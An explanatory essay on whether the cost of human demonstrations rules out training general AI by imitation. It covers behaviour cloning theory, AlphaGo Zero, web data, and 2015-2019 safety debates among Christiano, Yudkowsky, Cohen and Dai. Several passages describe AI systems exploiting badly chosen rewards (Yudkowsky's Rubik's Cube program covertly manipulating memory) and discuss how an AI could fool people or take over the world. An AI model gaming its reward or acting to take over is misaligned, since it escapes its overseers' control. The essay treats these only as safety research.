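# The cost of human demonstrations as an objection to training AI by imitation, and what web text changed

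## What the demonstration-cost objection claims

The demonstration-cost objection is an argument against an obvious way to build a general AI system, meaning one that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The approach is to collect examples of people working and train a system to imitate them. Until about 2019 many researchers thought this could not succeed. They expected that people would have to produce the examples specially, that a general system would need far too many of them, and that a method less reliant on human examples would succeed first. The argument predates the language models for which web text later supplied examples free. Its claims are worth considering separately because some could be true even if others are false.

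### Examples, scores and judgements

A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, which a system can then copy. For example, a record of driving can pair what the camera showed at each moment with how the driver moved the wheel, and a record of translation can pair an English sentence with a translator's French version. A *made-to-order demonstration* is one that somebody pays or asks a person to produce for training. A *found demonstration* comes from a person who did the task for some other reason, such as a newspaper's translator.

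*Imitation learning* means training a system to do what a person would do in the same situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it more generally, since the expert can also be a program. The expert supplies a set of data, typically pairs of a state (what the expert faced) and an action (what the expert did), and the learner tries to approximate the expert's *policy*, the rule that leads from states to actions. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

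loss = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded situation, aᵢ is what the person did in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the system assigns to that action. If the driver braked and the system had assigned braking a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the system had assigned it 0.1, the example adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the system to reduce the total loss.

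Imitation is common in AI, though engineers seldom call it that. Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. A language model similarly copies writers. In *pretraining*, its first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of writing. A *token* is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The situation is the text so far and the action is the token the writer put next, so a page of human prose amounts to several hundred very small demonstrations of writing.

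*Reinforcement learning* does not need examples. The system tries things, receives a score, and does more of what scored well. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program learned without seeing any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and after each round adjusted its network to predict better which moves to make and who would win. But Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say reinforcement learning usually takes thousands or millions of steps of interaction, while an imitator can learn directly from the expert's record.

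People can also supply the score themselves by giving *feedback*, a judgement of something the system produced. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the expert who rewards or penalises the learner's behaviour from the expert who shows how to do the task. A cook gives feedback by tasting a trainee's soup, and gives a demonstration by making the soup while the trainee watches. Both take the cook's time, though tasting is quicker.

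### The copycat

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, says that a main reason to use demonstrations is that rewards are hard to write. It notes that a robot may exploit a badly chosen reward in ways its designers did not want, and that letting it explore by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can show but few could write down as a rule.

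This is a nuisance in a kitchen robot, but in a very capable system it looked to some researchers like the central danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it in a commentary published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, a system earns its score by writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check whether the program solves the cube, but it is far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. The score depends only on whether the program solves the cube. Yudkowsky conceded that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its output would have the same properties as the person's own work. Neither he nor Christiano, whose proposals he was criticising, expected exact imitation to be feasible.

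Christiano described the plainest form of the idea in *Against mimicry*, one of his essays on the website Arbital. His "copycat" is an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place. Christiano valued how simple and robust this guarantee was. Nobody has to specify human values or foresee every way a score might go wrong.

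He briefly addressed two problems. A person is not a computer program, so it may be unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", but one can picture the user operating the system by remote control and ask the system to predict the user's inputs. The user may also be bad at the job, in which case the system can imitate a user who has help from other AI systems.

A third difficulty, which explains the essay's title, worried Christiano more. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way nearly indistinguishable from the person's. The person never stacks slowly and successfully, so under many natural measures of similarity, a robot that does so doesn't match the person at all, and the closest available copy is a robot that knocks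 the blocks over every time. The copycat's guarantee no longer applies once the copy is imperfect, and Christiano added that nobody would want it to apply in a case like this.

Even so, he expected imitation to fail in a fairly harmless way. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* (apprenticeship learning means imitation learning), he wrote that the hard part of most approaches to controlling AI is keeping a system's behaviour as intended while it grows more capable, whereas the hard part of imitation is keeping up with other systems. But builders whose imitators fall behind will replace or supplement them with something that may carry no comparable guarantee. This made the cost of training data a safety concern as well as a financial one.

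### The four premises

Nobody seems to have set the objection out formally. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. A general system needs examples that cover most of what people do.
2. People must make those examples to order.
3. The price of the examples therefore grows with the number of tasks, the number of examples per task and the skill that each task requires.
4. Rival methods need far fewer human examples, so imitators will arrive later or be weaker.

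The case for premise 1, on coverage, starts from a known weakness of behaviour cloning. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) explains that small mistakes carry the learner into states it has never seen, where it makes more mistakes, and so on. Recordings of a careful driver, for instance, contain few examples of how to get back from the wrong side of the road. *Physical AI* concludes more generally that low error on the recorded examples does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up in use. An expert can correct the learner wherever it ends up, but that means paying the expert again.

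This evidence concerns coverage within one task. The premise extends it to coverage across tasks, since a system with a million translated sentences still has no example of auditing a company's accounts. That extrapolation is reasonable if the system learns each task separately, but not if skill at some tasks carries over to others. The robotics evidence doesn't show which is the case.

Premise 2, that the examples must be made to order, is true of a task if no usable record of people doing it exists. Christiano thought this was normal for the research he had in mind. He wrote that his projects would need "idiosyncratic training data", and he would not have been surprised to pay thousands of dollars for it or to see researchers and volunteers spend hundreds of hours producing it, though he allowed an exception for anyone who got "really creative". The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* made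 the same assumption for a larger project. It proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, recording what they typed in response, and training a system on the record. Even then, the premise had exceptions. The versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero started from thousands of games that amateurs and professionals had played for their own reasons.

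If examples have to be made to order, premise 3 follows almost directly. Demonstrations come one at a time and are usually the scarcest resource, as Khanal and colleagues put it. *DREAM* (2026), a robotics paper, compares two ways of getting them. When a person steers the robot remotely, the cost grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, because the operator spends time on each one. When a computer generates demonstrations from a scan of the scene, set-up takes 36 minutes for one task and 95 for another, and each further demonstration takes a few seconds of machine time.

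Skilled work is more expensive to demonstrate, since it pays more per hour and often takes longer to show. In Yudkowsky's account of Christiano's own scheme, the people to be imitated would work for a single day, because nobody could collect enough month-long examples.

Premises 1 to 3 show at most that imitation is expensive. The objection needs the comparison in premise 4 to show that imitation is worse than the alternatives. The best evidence for premise 4 is AlphaGo Zero. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis gave cost as one reason for doing without human knowledge, which they wrote may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". Christiano made the general point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that learning to imitate someone is often harder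 than reaching the same goal by other means.

Go, however, has an exact rule for who won, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. Few jobs are like that. *Physical AI* reports that systems using human demonstrations solved some robot tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not. The premise is strong where a program can compute the score, and much weaker for tasks like handling wet cups.

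### What the bill might come to

Premise 3 amounts to a multiplication:

cost = tasks × examples per task × hours per example × hourly wage

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Demonstrating 10,000 tasks 1,000 times each, at half an hour per example and a wage of $30 an hour, would cost $150 million. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | $150 million |
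| Wage of $300 instead of $30 | $1.5 billion |
| A working day (8 hours) per example | $2.4 billion |
| A million tasks instead of 10,000 | $15 billion |
| A working month (160 hours) per example | $48 billion |

Doubling any factor doubles the total cost, but some factors can plausibly grow much more than others. A specialist might earn ten times the wage first assumed, but hardly a hundred times. The number of tasks has no obvious upper limit, especially if the AI is meant to be general, so for short tasks it has the largest effect on the total. For work that takes weeks, the hours per example can matter even more, and the two factors multiply, so a million month-long tasks would cost $4.8 trillion.

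Real figures for the smaller factors are easy to find in robotics. *Learning to Stack* (2026) reports 45 demonstrations of stacking cubes with a real robot in 30 minutes, or 40 seconds each, and 200 in virtual reality in the same time. At the invented wage, a real-world demonstration costs about 33 cents in labour, and a thousand cost about $330. The paper does not claim that its demonstrations produced a robust cube-stacking robot, though, and even toy problems can take a surprising number of examples. Khanal and colleagues ran one of their tests on a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles, with a person as the expert. After 20 demonstrations, the learner succeeded from 48.9% of new starting positions. Another 20 raised that to between 84.9% and 92.4%, depending on how the learner chose what to ask for.

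The formula also assumes that every task costs the full price, however many tasks the system has already learned. If earlier learning cut the examples needed for each task from 1,000 to 10, the $15 billion bill for a million tasks would fall to $150 million. Found demonstrations would also lower the bill, since nobody pays wages for them, though collecting and cleaning them costs something. Whether any of these totals is too high depends on what the rival method costs, which the formula leaves out.

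### Three objections that free examples would not answer

Even if demonstrations were free, three other objections that people often confuse with the cost objection would remain. First, an imitator may be unable to exceed its teachers, because, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress, the method aims to replicate the expert's behaviour, not to discover better strategies. Second, it may copy badly, like the robot that knocks over its blocks, and more examples won't speed up an arm whose motor is too slow. Third, it may be dangerous. One participant in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* feared that a system in training might learn to plan before it learned to plan within human limits.

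## Paying for human examples before large language models, 1950 to 2017

In the article that proposed the Turing test, Turing (1950) made an early estimate of the human labour needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He would have been surprised if the machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, which by his figures is half the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that about sixty people working at that pace might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. (Working every day, they would produce just under 1.1 billion digits.) He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

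Turing's sixty workers would have written instructions rather than given demonstrations, but both methods take more hours of human work the more the machine has to know. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simple program that could learn as a child does, then educating it. He assumed this would take about as much work as educating a human child. He doubted that rewards and punishments would be enough, because each one gives the pupil so little information. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language as well. Demonstrations also give more information than rewards. Showing a pupil where to play first in Go picks out one of the board's 361 points, whereas telling it that it lost picks out one of two results.

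For decades, though, many researchers went on entering knowledge by hand. Builders of expert systems turned specialists' knowledge into if-then rules, and Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat and Marcus still defended the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), because a person can inspect each step of the machine's reasoning and trace the source of each piece of knowledge, but someone has to write each piece. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google reported that Project Halo had spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook, and pointed out that nobody could afford that for a trillion web pages. Cost may not be the main reason Cyc won few followers. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed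 Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside the company Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that this was because the system was closed.

### Longer tasks, more demonstrations

An expert demonstrating a task doesn't have to write any rules, but may have to do the task a great many times. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly the compounding of small mistakes, described in the previous section, can hurt performance on long tasks.

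Suppose a task has T steps. In the situations the expert meets, the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability e. If mistakes had no consequences, as when a program labels a pile of unrelated photographs, the clone would make about Te of them. But its actions affect what it faces next, so after one mistake it may get every later step wrong. The chance that it has slipped by step t is at most te, and adding this up over all T steps gives about T²e/2. The bound has the same form. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1:

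cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²e

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the result depends heavily on what a mistake leads to.

| What a mistake leads to | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing; later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| The clone stays wrong until another slip puts it right | about 29 |
| Every later step is wrong | about 37 |
| Every later step is wrong, and the errors all fall on the first step | 100 |

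The second row uses a formula that Ross and colleagues take from an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The last row reaches the bound. A clone with an average error of 1% over 100 steps can get the first step wrong every time and the other 99 right, and if that first mistake is fatal, the clone fails throughout.

In the standard analysis, the error rate e is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. If a task becomes ten times longer, e must fall to a hundredth of its old value to keep T²e constant, so the expert has to give a hundred times as many demonstrations. Each also takes ten times as long, so the expert's hours rise a thousandfold. The cost formula in the previous section treated hours per example and examples per task as separate factors, but here increasing the first also increases the second.

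Ross and colleagues tested a remedy on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off the edge. A person steered, and a simple program learned to predict the steering from the picture on the screen. They found that more laps by the human driver did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not teach the program how to recover from its own mistakes. They then let the program steer and had the person supply the correct steering for the situations it got into. They added those corrections to the data, retrained the program on everything, and repeated the process, which they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. With about 1,000 data points per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

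Fifteen rounds make about 15,000 steering decisions. At five decisions a second, that is some 50 minutes of driving, for one track and a kart moving at a fixed speed. In a second test, on a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so no person had to supply the 100,000 examples. Plain cloning stopped improving there too. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, and the cloned Mario often got stuck once it was pressed up against one. Mistakes do less harm in some other tasks. When Ross and colleagues had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue, ordinary imitation got 83.6% of the characters right and DAgger 85.5%. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses.

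In theory, corrections improve the bound from T²e to uTe. Here e is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty over the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 5 in the 100-step case, the bound falls from 100 to 5. If a mistake can't be repaired, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. Either way, the expert has to remain available throughout training.

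The quadratic growth was partly a product of the analysis, as Foster, Block and Misra showed fourteen years later in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied cloning with the log loss given in the previous section, which is also used to train language models. They assumed that the same model chooses the action at every step, that some setting of the model would match the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Under those conditions, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T, and asking the expert for corrections brings no general improvement.

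Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the expert would be in the same situations until the clone first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to test for departures. A candidate that would depart from the expert in one run out of ten has only about a 4% chance of matching 30 recorded runs, whether a run has a hundred steps or a million. This means that fewer demonstrations are enough to train a good clone, though it doesn't improve a clone that already has a 1% error rate. A task ten times longer needs ten times as many demonstrations, each ten times as long, so it takes a hundred times the expert's hours instead of a thousand.

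People, however, do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that for such experts quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Growth becomes linear again if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone worse, but the experts it copied were programs. They also warn that the theory may not hold if the model cannot represent the expert. The kart program applied a linear formula to an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Such a formula almost certainly could not represent a human driver, which may be why corrections helped the program so much.

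Premise 3, about how the price of examples grows, is therefore weaker than it looked in 2010, at least for large models that apply the same network at every step. But in 2015 a researcher could support the pessimistic view with a theorem and an experiment in which a kart fell off the track.

### Demonstrations that somebody else had paid for

Theorists of imitation assumed that an expert was available to produce demonstrations. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to start from the data that already existed. They observed that the biggest successes of machine learning in language software were speech recognition and translation, although these are much harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. They attributed this to the fact that people translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes. The European Union and news agencies need translations and broadcasters need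 captions, and this work produces a large training set of paired inputs and outputs that was available, as they put it, "in the wild".

Hardly anyone parses sentences (marks their grammatical structure) as part of their ordinary work, so examples of parsing have to come from skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. Translation is harder and takes years to learn, but its examples were cheaper for researchers because someone else had already paid the translators. For tasks like translation, premise 2, that people must make the examples to order, is false, and the price of examples no longer depends on the skill involved.

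Examples found on the web were messier than commissioned ones, but far more plentiful. Halevy and colleagues compared the Brown Corpus, a million English words with carefully corrected grammatical labels, with a set of word counts that Google released in 2006. Google's set had no such labels and came from unfiltered web pages full of spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. But it covered a trillion words, a million times as many, and they thought this outweighed its faults. They also described a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. The program did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions, which is more than anyone would have commissioned for that purpose.

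"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) comes close to the later answer to the cost objection, which was to train language models on web text. It says that web collections captured "even very rare aspects of human behavior", and that a trillion words might be enough to model some tasks completely, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". The methods of 2009 could extract little of it. Translation systems mostly memorised phrases, and language models counted how often short runs of words occurred.

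The argument also covered only tasks for which people already record both the input and the output, as published translations and captioned broadcasts do. An electrician who finds a fault leaves a working circuit and perhaps an invoice, but usually no record of what she checked or in what order. Someone who followed the essay's advice in 2009 would have built good systems for the recorded tasks but would still have had to pay for examples of the rest.

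### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, training without human examples had a major success in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, argues for this approach on the grounds that expert data is expensive and scarce, and that even reliable data may limit what a system can learn from it.

Their program, AlphaGo Zero, combined a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. The search explores these moves in 1,600 simulations and usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The network was still a kind of imitator, because the part of its training loss that concerns moves has the same form as the loss in behaviour cloning, with the search in the expert's place. But each demonstrated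 move took about 0.4 seconds of computing instead of a person's paid time. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Hiring two people to play each of those games would have cost about $294 million, assuming an hour per game and the previous section's hypothetical wage of $30 an hour.

AlphaGo Zero had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so its 100 to 0 victory doesn't by itself show that human examples were holding the older program back. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were worth around 600 points each on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from the Go server KGS. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in its test set, better than any earlier system.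 It started out stronger than the self-taught program and remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

This comparison strengthens the case for premise 4, that rival methods would need far fewer human examples and reach the goal sooner or do better, because the imitator lost even with the same network design. It provides little evidence about cost, though. The KGS games were found demonstrations, and buying more would probably not have let the imitator win, since it already predicted human moves very well and those moves were not good enough. The limit that human skill places on imitation is a separate objection from cost.

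Human examples also did no lasting harm to a system that later learned in other ways. AlphaGo Master used the same training algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60 to 0 in online games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

Few jobs have rules as exact as Go's. The rules determine both who has won and what position follows each move, so the program's search could try out moves without being wrong about the immediate result. The strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. Under the scoring rules that people use, the result is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. The researchers therefore trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which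 a computer can apply even when the boundaries are unsettled. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach was most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden from either player.

Scoring the games was also free, and Turing's remark about rewards suggests why this was essential. The result of a game of Go shows only who won, so a program that learns from results needs a great many of them. If a person had to judge each of the 4.9 million games, at five minutes per game, the judging would take about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. Reinforcement learning without a computable score therefore has its own labour costs, unless it can learn from far fewer results.

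Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding, reducing energy consumption and the search for new materials. In each of these, someone can measure or calculate how good an answer is. But a program cannot simulate how the other side will react to a draft contract, or calculate whether the draft is good. Reinforcement learning later became a standard part of training language models, but in 2017 AlphaGo Zero offered no way to learn this kind of work without people to demonstrate it or judge the results.

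## The objection in writing on AI safety, 2015 to 2019

Writers on AI safety had a particular reason to care about the cost of demonstrations, because some of them hoped imitation could replace riskier training methods. They raised the objection between 2015 and 2019, but mostly in passing. Its plainest statement is part of a sentence in a 2019 forum comment. Christiano, who wrote several essays on imitation in these years, worried more about the cost of feedback.

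### Stored answers and fresh feedback

Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, one of those essays, explains why, using the example of a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People can write answers to a large number of questions, and the system can learn to answer as they did. Engineers can then train any number of other systems on the same question-answer pairs. Alternatively, the system can answer and people can score its answers. But those scores apply only to that system's answers. Another system will give different answers, which people also have to score, and because a system's answers change as it learns, people have to keep scoring throughout training.

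Scoring an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but each new system needs new scores, so which method is cheaper depends on how many systems are trained. Suppose, with invented prices, that an answer costs $3 to write and 50 cents to score, and that training a system takes 10,000 written answers or 10,000 scores. The written answers cost $30,000 once and can be reused for every system. The scores cost $5,000 per system, which comes to $30,000 for six systems and $100,000 for twenty.

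Christiano still wanted feedback, because he thought training on stored answers threw away most of the structure of the task. In the simplest version, an answer unlike the person's gets no credit, however good it is. The system also has to answer as a person would, even when another response would suit it better, such as admitting that it doesn't know a common-sense fact. And in a long conversation, users will react to its peculiar mistakes in ways that the stored questions don't cover. So he looked for ways to get more out of limited feedback. A second model could learn to predict people's scores and do some of the scoring for them, or people could focus on the cases likely to teach the system most. He expected researchers working on this to have many ordinary labelled examples and little feedback, which is nearly the reverse of the situation in the demonstration-cost objection, where examples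 are scarce.

But stored examples are less of an advantage if each learner needs its own. Christiano allowed that imitating people in complex domains might require asking them what to do in situations the learner had got itself into, and he cited Ross and Bagnell's work on compounding mistakes. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, describes a different case. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. A classifier trained to tell the two players apart may treat collecting the star as the sign of a human. A learner trained to fool the classifier will then try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means. Christiano proposed having the person play again without collecting stars, retraining the classifier, and repeating the process. The new recordings suit a learner that can't collect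 stars but may be of little use to others.

Christiano did not call imitation impractical because of any of this, and in February 2016 he described it as "a dominant training paradigm". He still thought that copying a person was often harder than reaching the same goal directly, but he wrote on Arbital that he did not expect this difficulty to become radically worse as systems grew more capable. He expected a strong enough learner to need less from its demonstrators, since it could work out a human-like way to do a new task. If so, the cost of examples does not grow in proportion to the number of tasks, and premise 3 fails for the most capable systems. The thousands of dollars he was ready to spend on idiosyncratic data were a research budget, and he did not present them as a reason to give up the method.

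### One trusted person's answers

In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed "robust human imitation" among eight research topics. They wanted a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue, and one candidate was to do what a trusted person would do after some time to think. They asked for a scoring method that always gave better imitations better scores. The method would also have to rule out strategies such as operating on the person's brain to learn more about them, which a system might try if it pursued accurate prediction by any available means.

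To make the problem precise, they imagined a system that receives a question x and must produce an answer y like one a particular person would give. It has a large corpus of that person's earlier answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). They asked how to train the system with a statistical guarantee that it would eventually give good answers reliably. One method they considered uses a second system to distinguish the first system's answers from the person's, and trains the first to produce answers that the second can't tell apart from the person's. If the second system can detect differences in grammar but not in content, the first will learn only to write grammatical answers.

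This set-up assumes the corpus already exists. At ten minutes an answer, one person working 2,000 hours a year would produce 12,000 answers a year, and hiring more people wouldn't help, because the answers have to be that person's. Taylor and colleagues gave no figure for n. The expensive human input they discussed was feedback. They described "scalable oversight", a topic from another research agenda, as the problem of supervising AI systems when feedback from people is expensive.

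Their own doubt about imitation was the same as Christiano's. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, or a topologist answering mathematical questions, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that person. Building that model might be significantly harder than training a system to do the engineering. Even if the data cost nothing, this would support premise 4, that rival methods will succeed sooner.

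### A house with a computer

Michael Cohen, who works on mathematical models of AI agents, raised the subject again in 2019. He asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* whether large numbers of human imitations, running faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. His main critic in the discussion was apparently Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on the same forums. The critic suggested that designers could combine human imitations with an oracle, a system that only makes predictions or answers questions, and Dai made the same suggestion in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, posted in August 2019.

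Cohen's data would come from a group of people in a house with a computer. Their keystrokes would be the actions to imitate, and everything that happened between keystrokes would be the situation they were responding to. He wanted happy people who earnestly tried to follow instructions. Once the recordings were long enough, the designers would freeze the learned policy and run copies of it.

In later comments he added that people would take turns at the computer and do the kinds of work he wanted from the imitations, such as writing code, monitoring other computers, managing staff, making money and phishing. Several households could contribute to one record, with a number before each observation identifying the household. A system trained on the whole record would imitate household 2 whenever its input began with a 2. It could learn from all the households, so no household would have to demonstrate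 everything.

Cohen also had a rule for when to ask people for a demonstration. The system assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the household behaves. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects those probabilities to shift if it watches the household act. If the expected shift is above a threshold, the household acts and the system learns from it. Otherwise the system does what it predicts the household would do. Suppose two hypotheses remain, one in which the household reports a suspicious email and one in which it deletes it. If they are equally likely, watching the household yields one bit of information. If one has a probability of 99%, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits. If the system is already certain that the household decides by tossing a coin, the gain is zero, because another toss would teach it nothing about the household. Cohen admitted that there was no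 obvious way to calculate the expected shift with an ordinary neural network, but he thought an approximation would make the system less efficient, not less safe.

Under such a rule, the hours the household must spend depend on how often something new comes up. If people stepped in for one action in a thousand, a rate Cohen used as an illustration, they would have to supply a thousand of a system's first million actions.

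Those thousand would be awkward to supply, though. The imitations would run faster than people, so a person called in to act would not have seen most of what had happened. Cohen thought the person could read the last hundred or so actions and rely on good notes. Dai asked how that would work for someone called in halfway through writing a program. The person would have to work out what the imitation had been trying to do, and Dai said the result would be an imitation of a programmer with amnesia. Cohen accepted the description, but added that one action could be a large chunk of the program. He also withdrew his suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook. In the kart experiment described in the previous section, the driver could correct the program by looking at the screen, whereas someone correcting a half-written program might first have to read for hours.

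### Why Dai expected general AI to come first

Dai's first objection to the proposal was that imitations accurate enough to be as safe as people would probably take more computing power, research or other resources to create than a general AI of human ability. Far fewer of the systems one might build would qualify as such imitations, he wrote, and creating them required "much more specific and expensive training data".

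Cohen disagreed, and Dai then explained that he expected people to create general AI by using a crude learning method, such as evolution or the gradual adjustment of a neural network, with a great deal of computing power and data. The crude method is wasteful, but it doesn't need data about people because it only has to find a good general learner, which can then efficiently learn what it needs to know about people. But to make an imitator, the crude method has to produce an accurate model of people directly, so it uses data about people wastefully.

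Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crude method needs a million examples and a smart learner needs a thousand, and that examples of people cost $15 each while all other examples are free. The general AI uses a million free examples and a thousand examples of people, which cost $15,000. The imitator uses a million examples of people, which cost $15 million. If examples of people were also free, this part of Dai's case would depend on how many of them exist and how much computing it takes to learn from them.

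His point about targets was that very few of the many possible generally intelligent systems would behave like a person, and it did not depend on the cost of demonstrations. Another participant made a similar point about information. Watching people try to solve a puzzle gives a rough idea of how intelligent they are, but a full description of human values would take a great deal of data. The participant therefore expected that a system built with only a little data would be good at pursuing goals but have the wrong ones.

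Dai also thought an imitator would waste effort on detail. A general AI can model people only as closely as its task requires, but an imitator has to reproduce even their slips and biases, and the way a particular picture may bring back an old memory, because nobody knows which parts of a mind are safe to approximate. He guessed that this was why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had. The order mattered because Cohen wanted the imitations to prevent dangerous AI, which they could not do if dangerous AI came first.

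### Cohen's replies

Cohen thought an imitator and a general AI had about equally hard things to learn, not that the imitator had more, and he expected them to need about the same amount of data. A general AI has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator has to model a household of people who have a model of the world in their heads. A general AI also has to plan, which takes extra computing.

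Cohen thought Dai's argument about crude methods wrongly compared a general learner that had not yet studied anything in particular with a predictor already trained on people. He argued that if a crude process can find a smart general learner, it can also find a smart general predictor, which will then learn about people just as efficiently. In the invented example, both would need only a thousand examples of people. Dai did not rebut this point about data, but answered that a predictor produced in this way might be too convoluted for anyone to know whether it would stay as safe as a person in unfamiliar situations. Cohen agreed that he would not trust the product of simulated evolution, and said he had been imagining something different. He sent Dai the details privately because they concerned how to make AI more capable.

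Cohen replied to the point about irrelevant detail that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. If the household is checking a video for anything suspicious, the system need not predict how the same people would run a spy network. A general AI choosing between plans, by contrast, has to predict how people would respond to each plan, including the ones it rejects. He granted that an imitator would waste some effort on quirks, but thought it would be little. He was also unpersuaded by the example of video games, because a program that plays against copies of itself already has a model of its opponents, an advantage it would lose in a world full of people unlike itself.

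He conceded that reinforcement learning needs less data than imitation for some individual tasks, far less for chess and somewhat less for driving. But his claim was about taking over the world, which he thought would require a good model of how people reason about strategy and how to fool them. Suppose a learner needs h steps of experience to predict people well. An imitator is then ready after h steps, while a dangerous agent needs h + d, where d is the number of steps it takes to learn everything else it needs, so with equal resources the imitator is ready first.

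The argument works only if the agent needs all of h. Dai thought an AI might kill everyone without a very good model of human strategy, and that it would need to know little about human values except that people would probably oppose its plans. He also pointed out that builders of general AI could profit earlier from systems for jobs that don't involve modelling people, and use the money to pay for more computing power. Cohen called this a good point. Dai remained sceptical of the proposal, but no more than of other approaches to safety, and thought it might be worth including as one of several.

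### Yudkowsky's missing challenges

Dai got the idea that imitation was expensive partly from Yudkowsky. In the commentary that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky mentions having challenged Christiano about how perfect imitation "would be very expensive". Dai could not find these challenges and asked whether anyone knew the arguments. Cohen answered with arguments of his own, and nobody seems to have found a published version of Yudkowsky's since.

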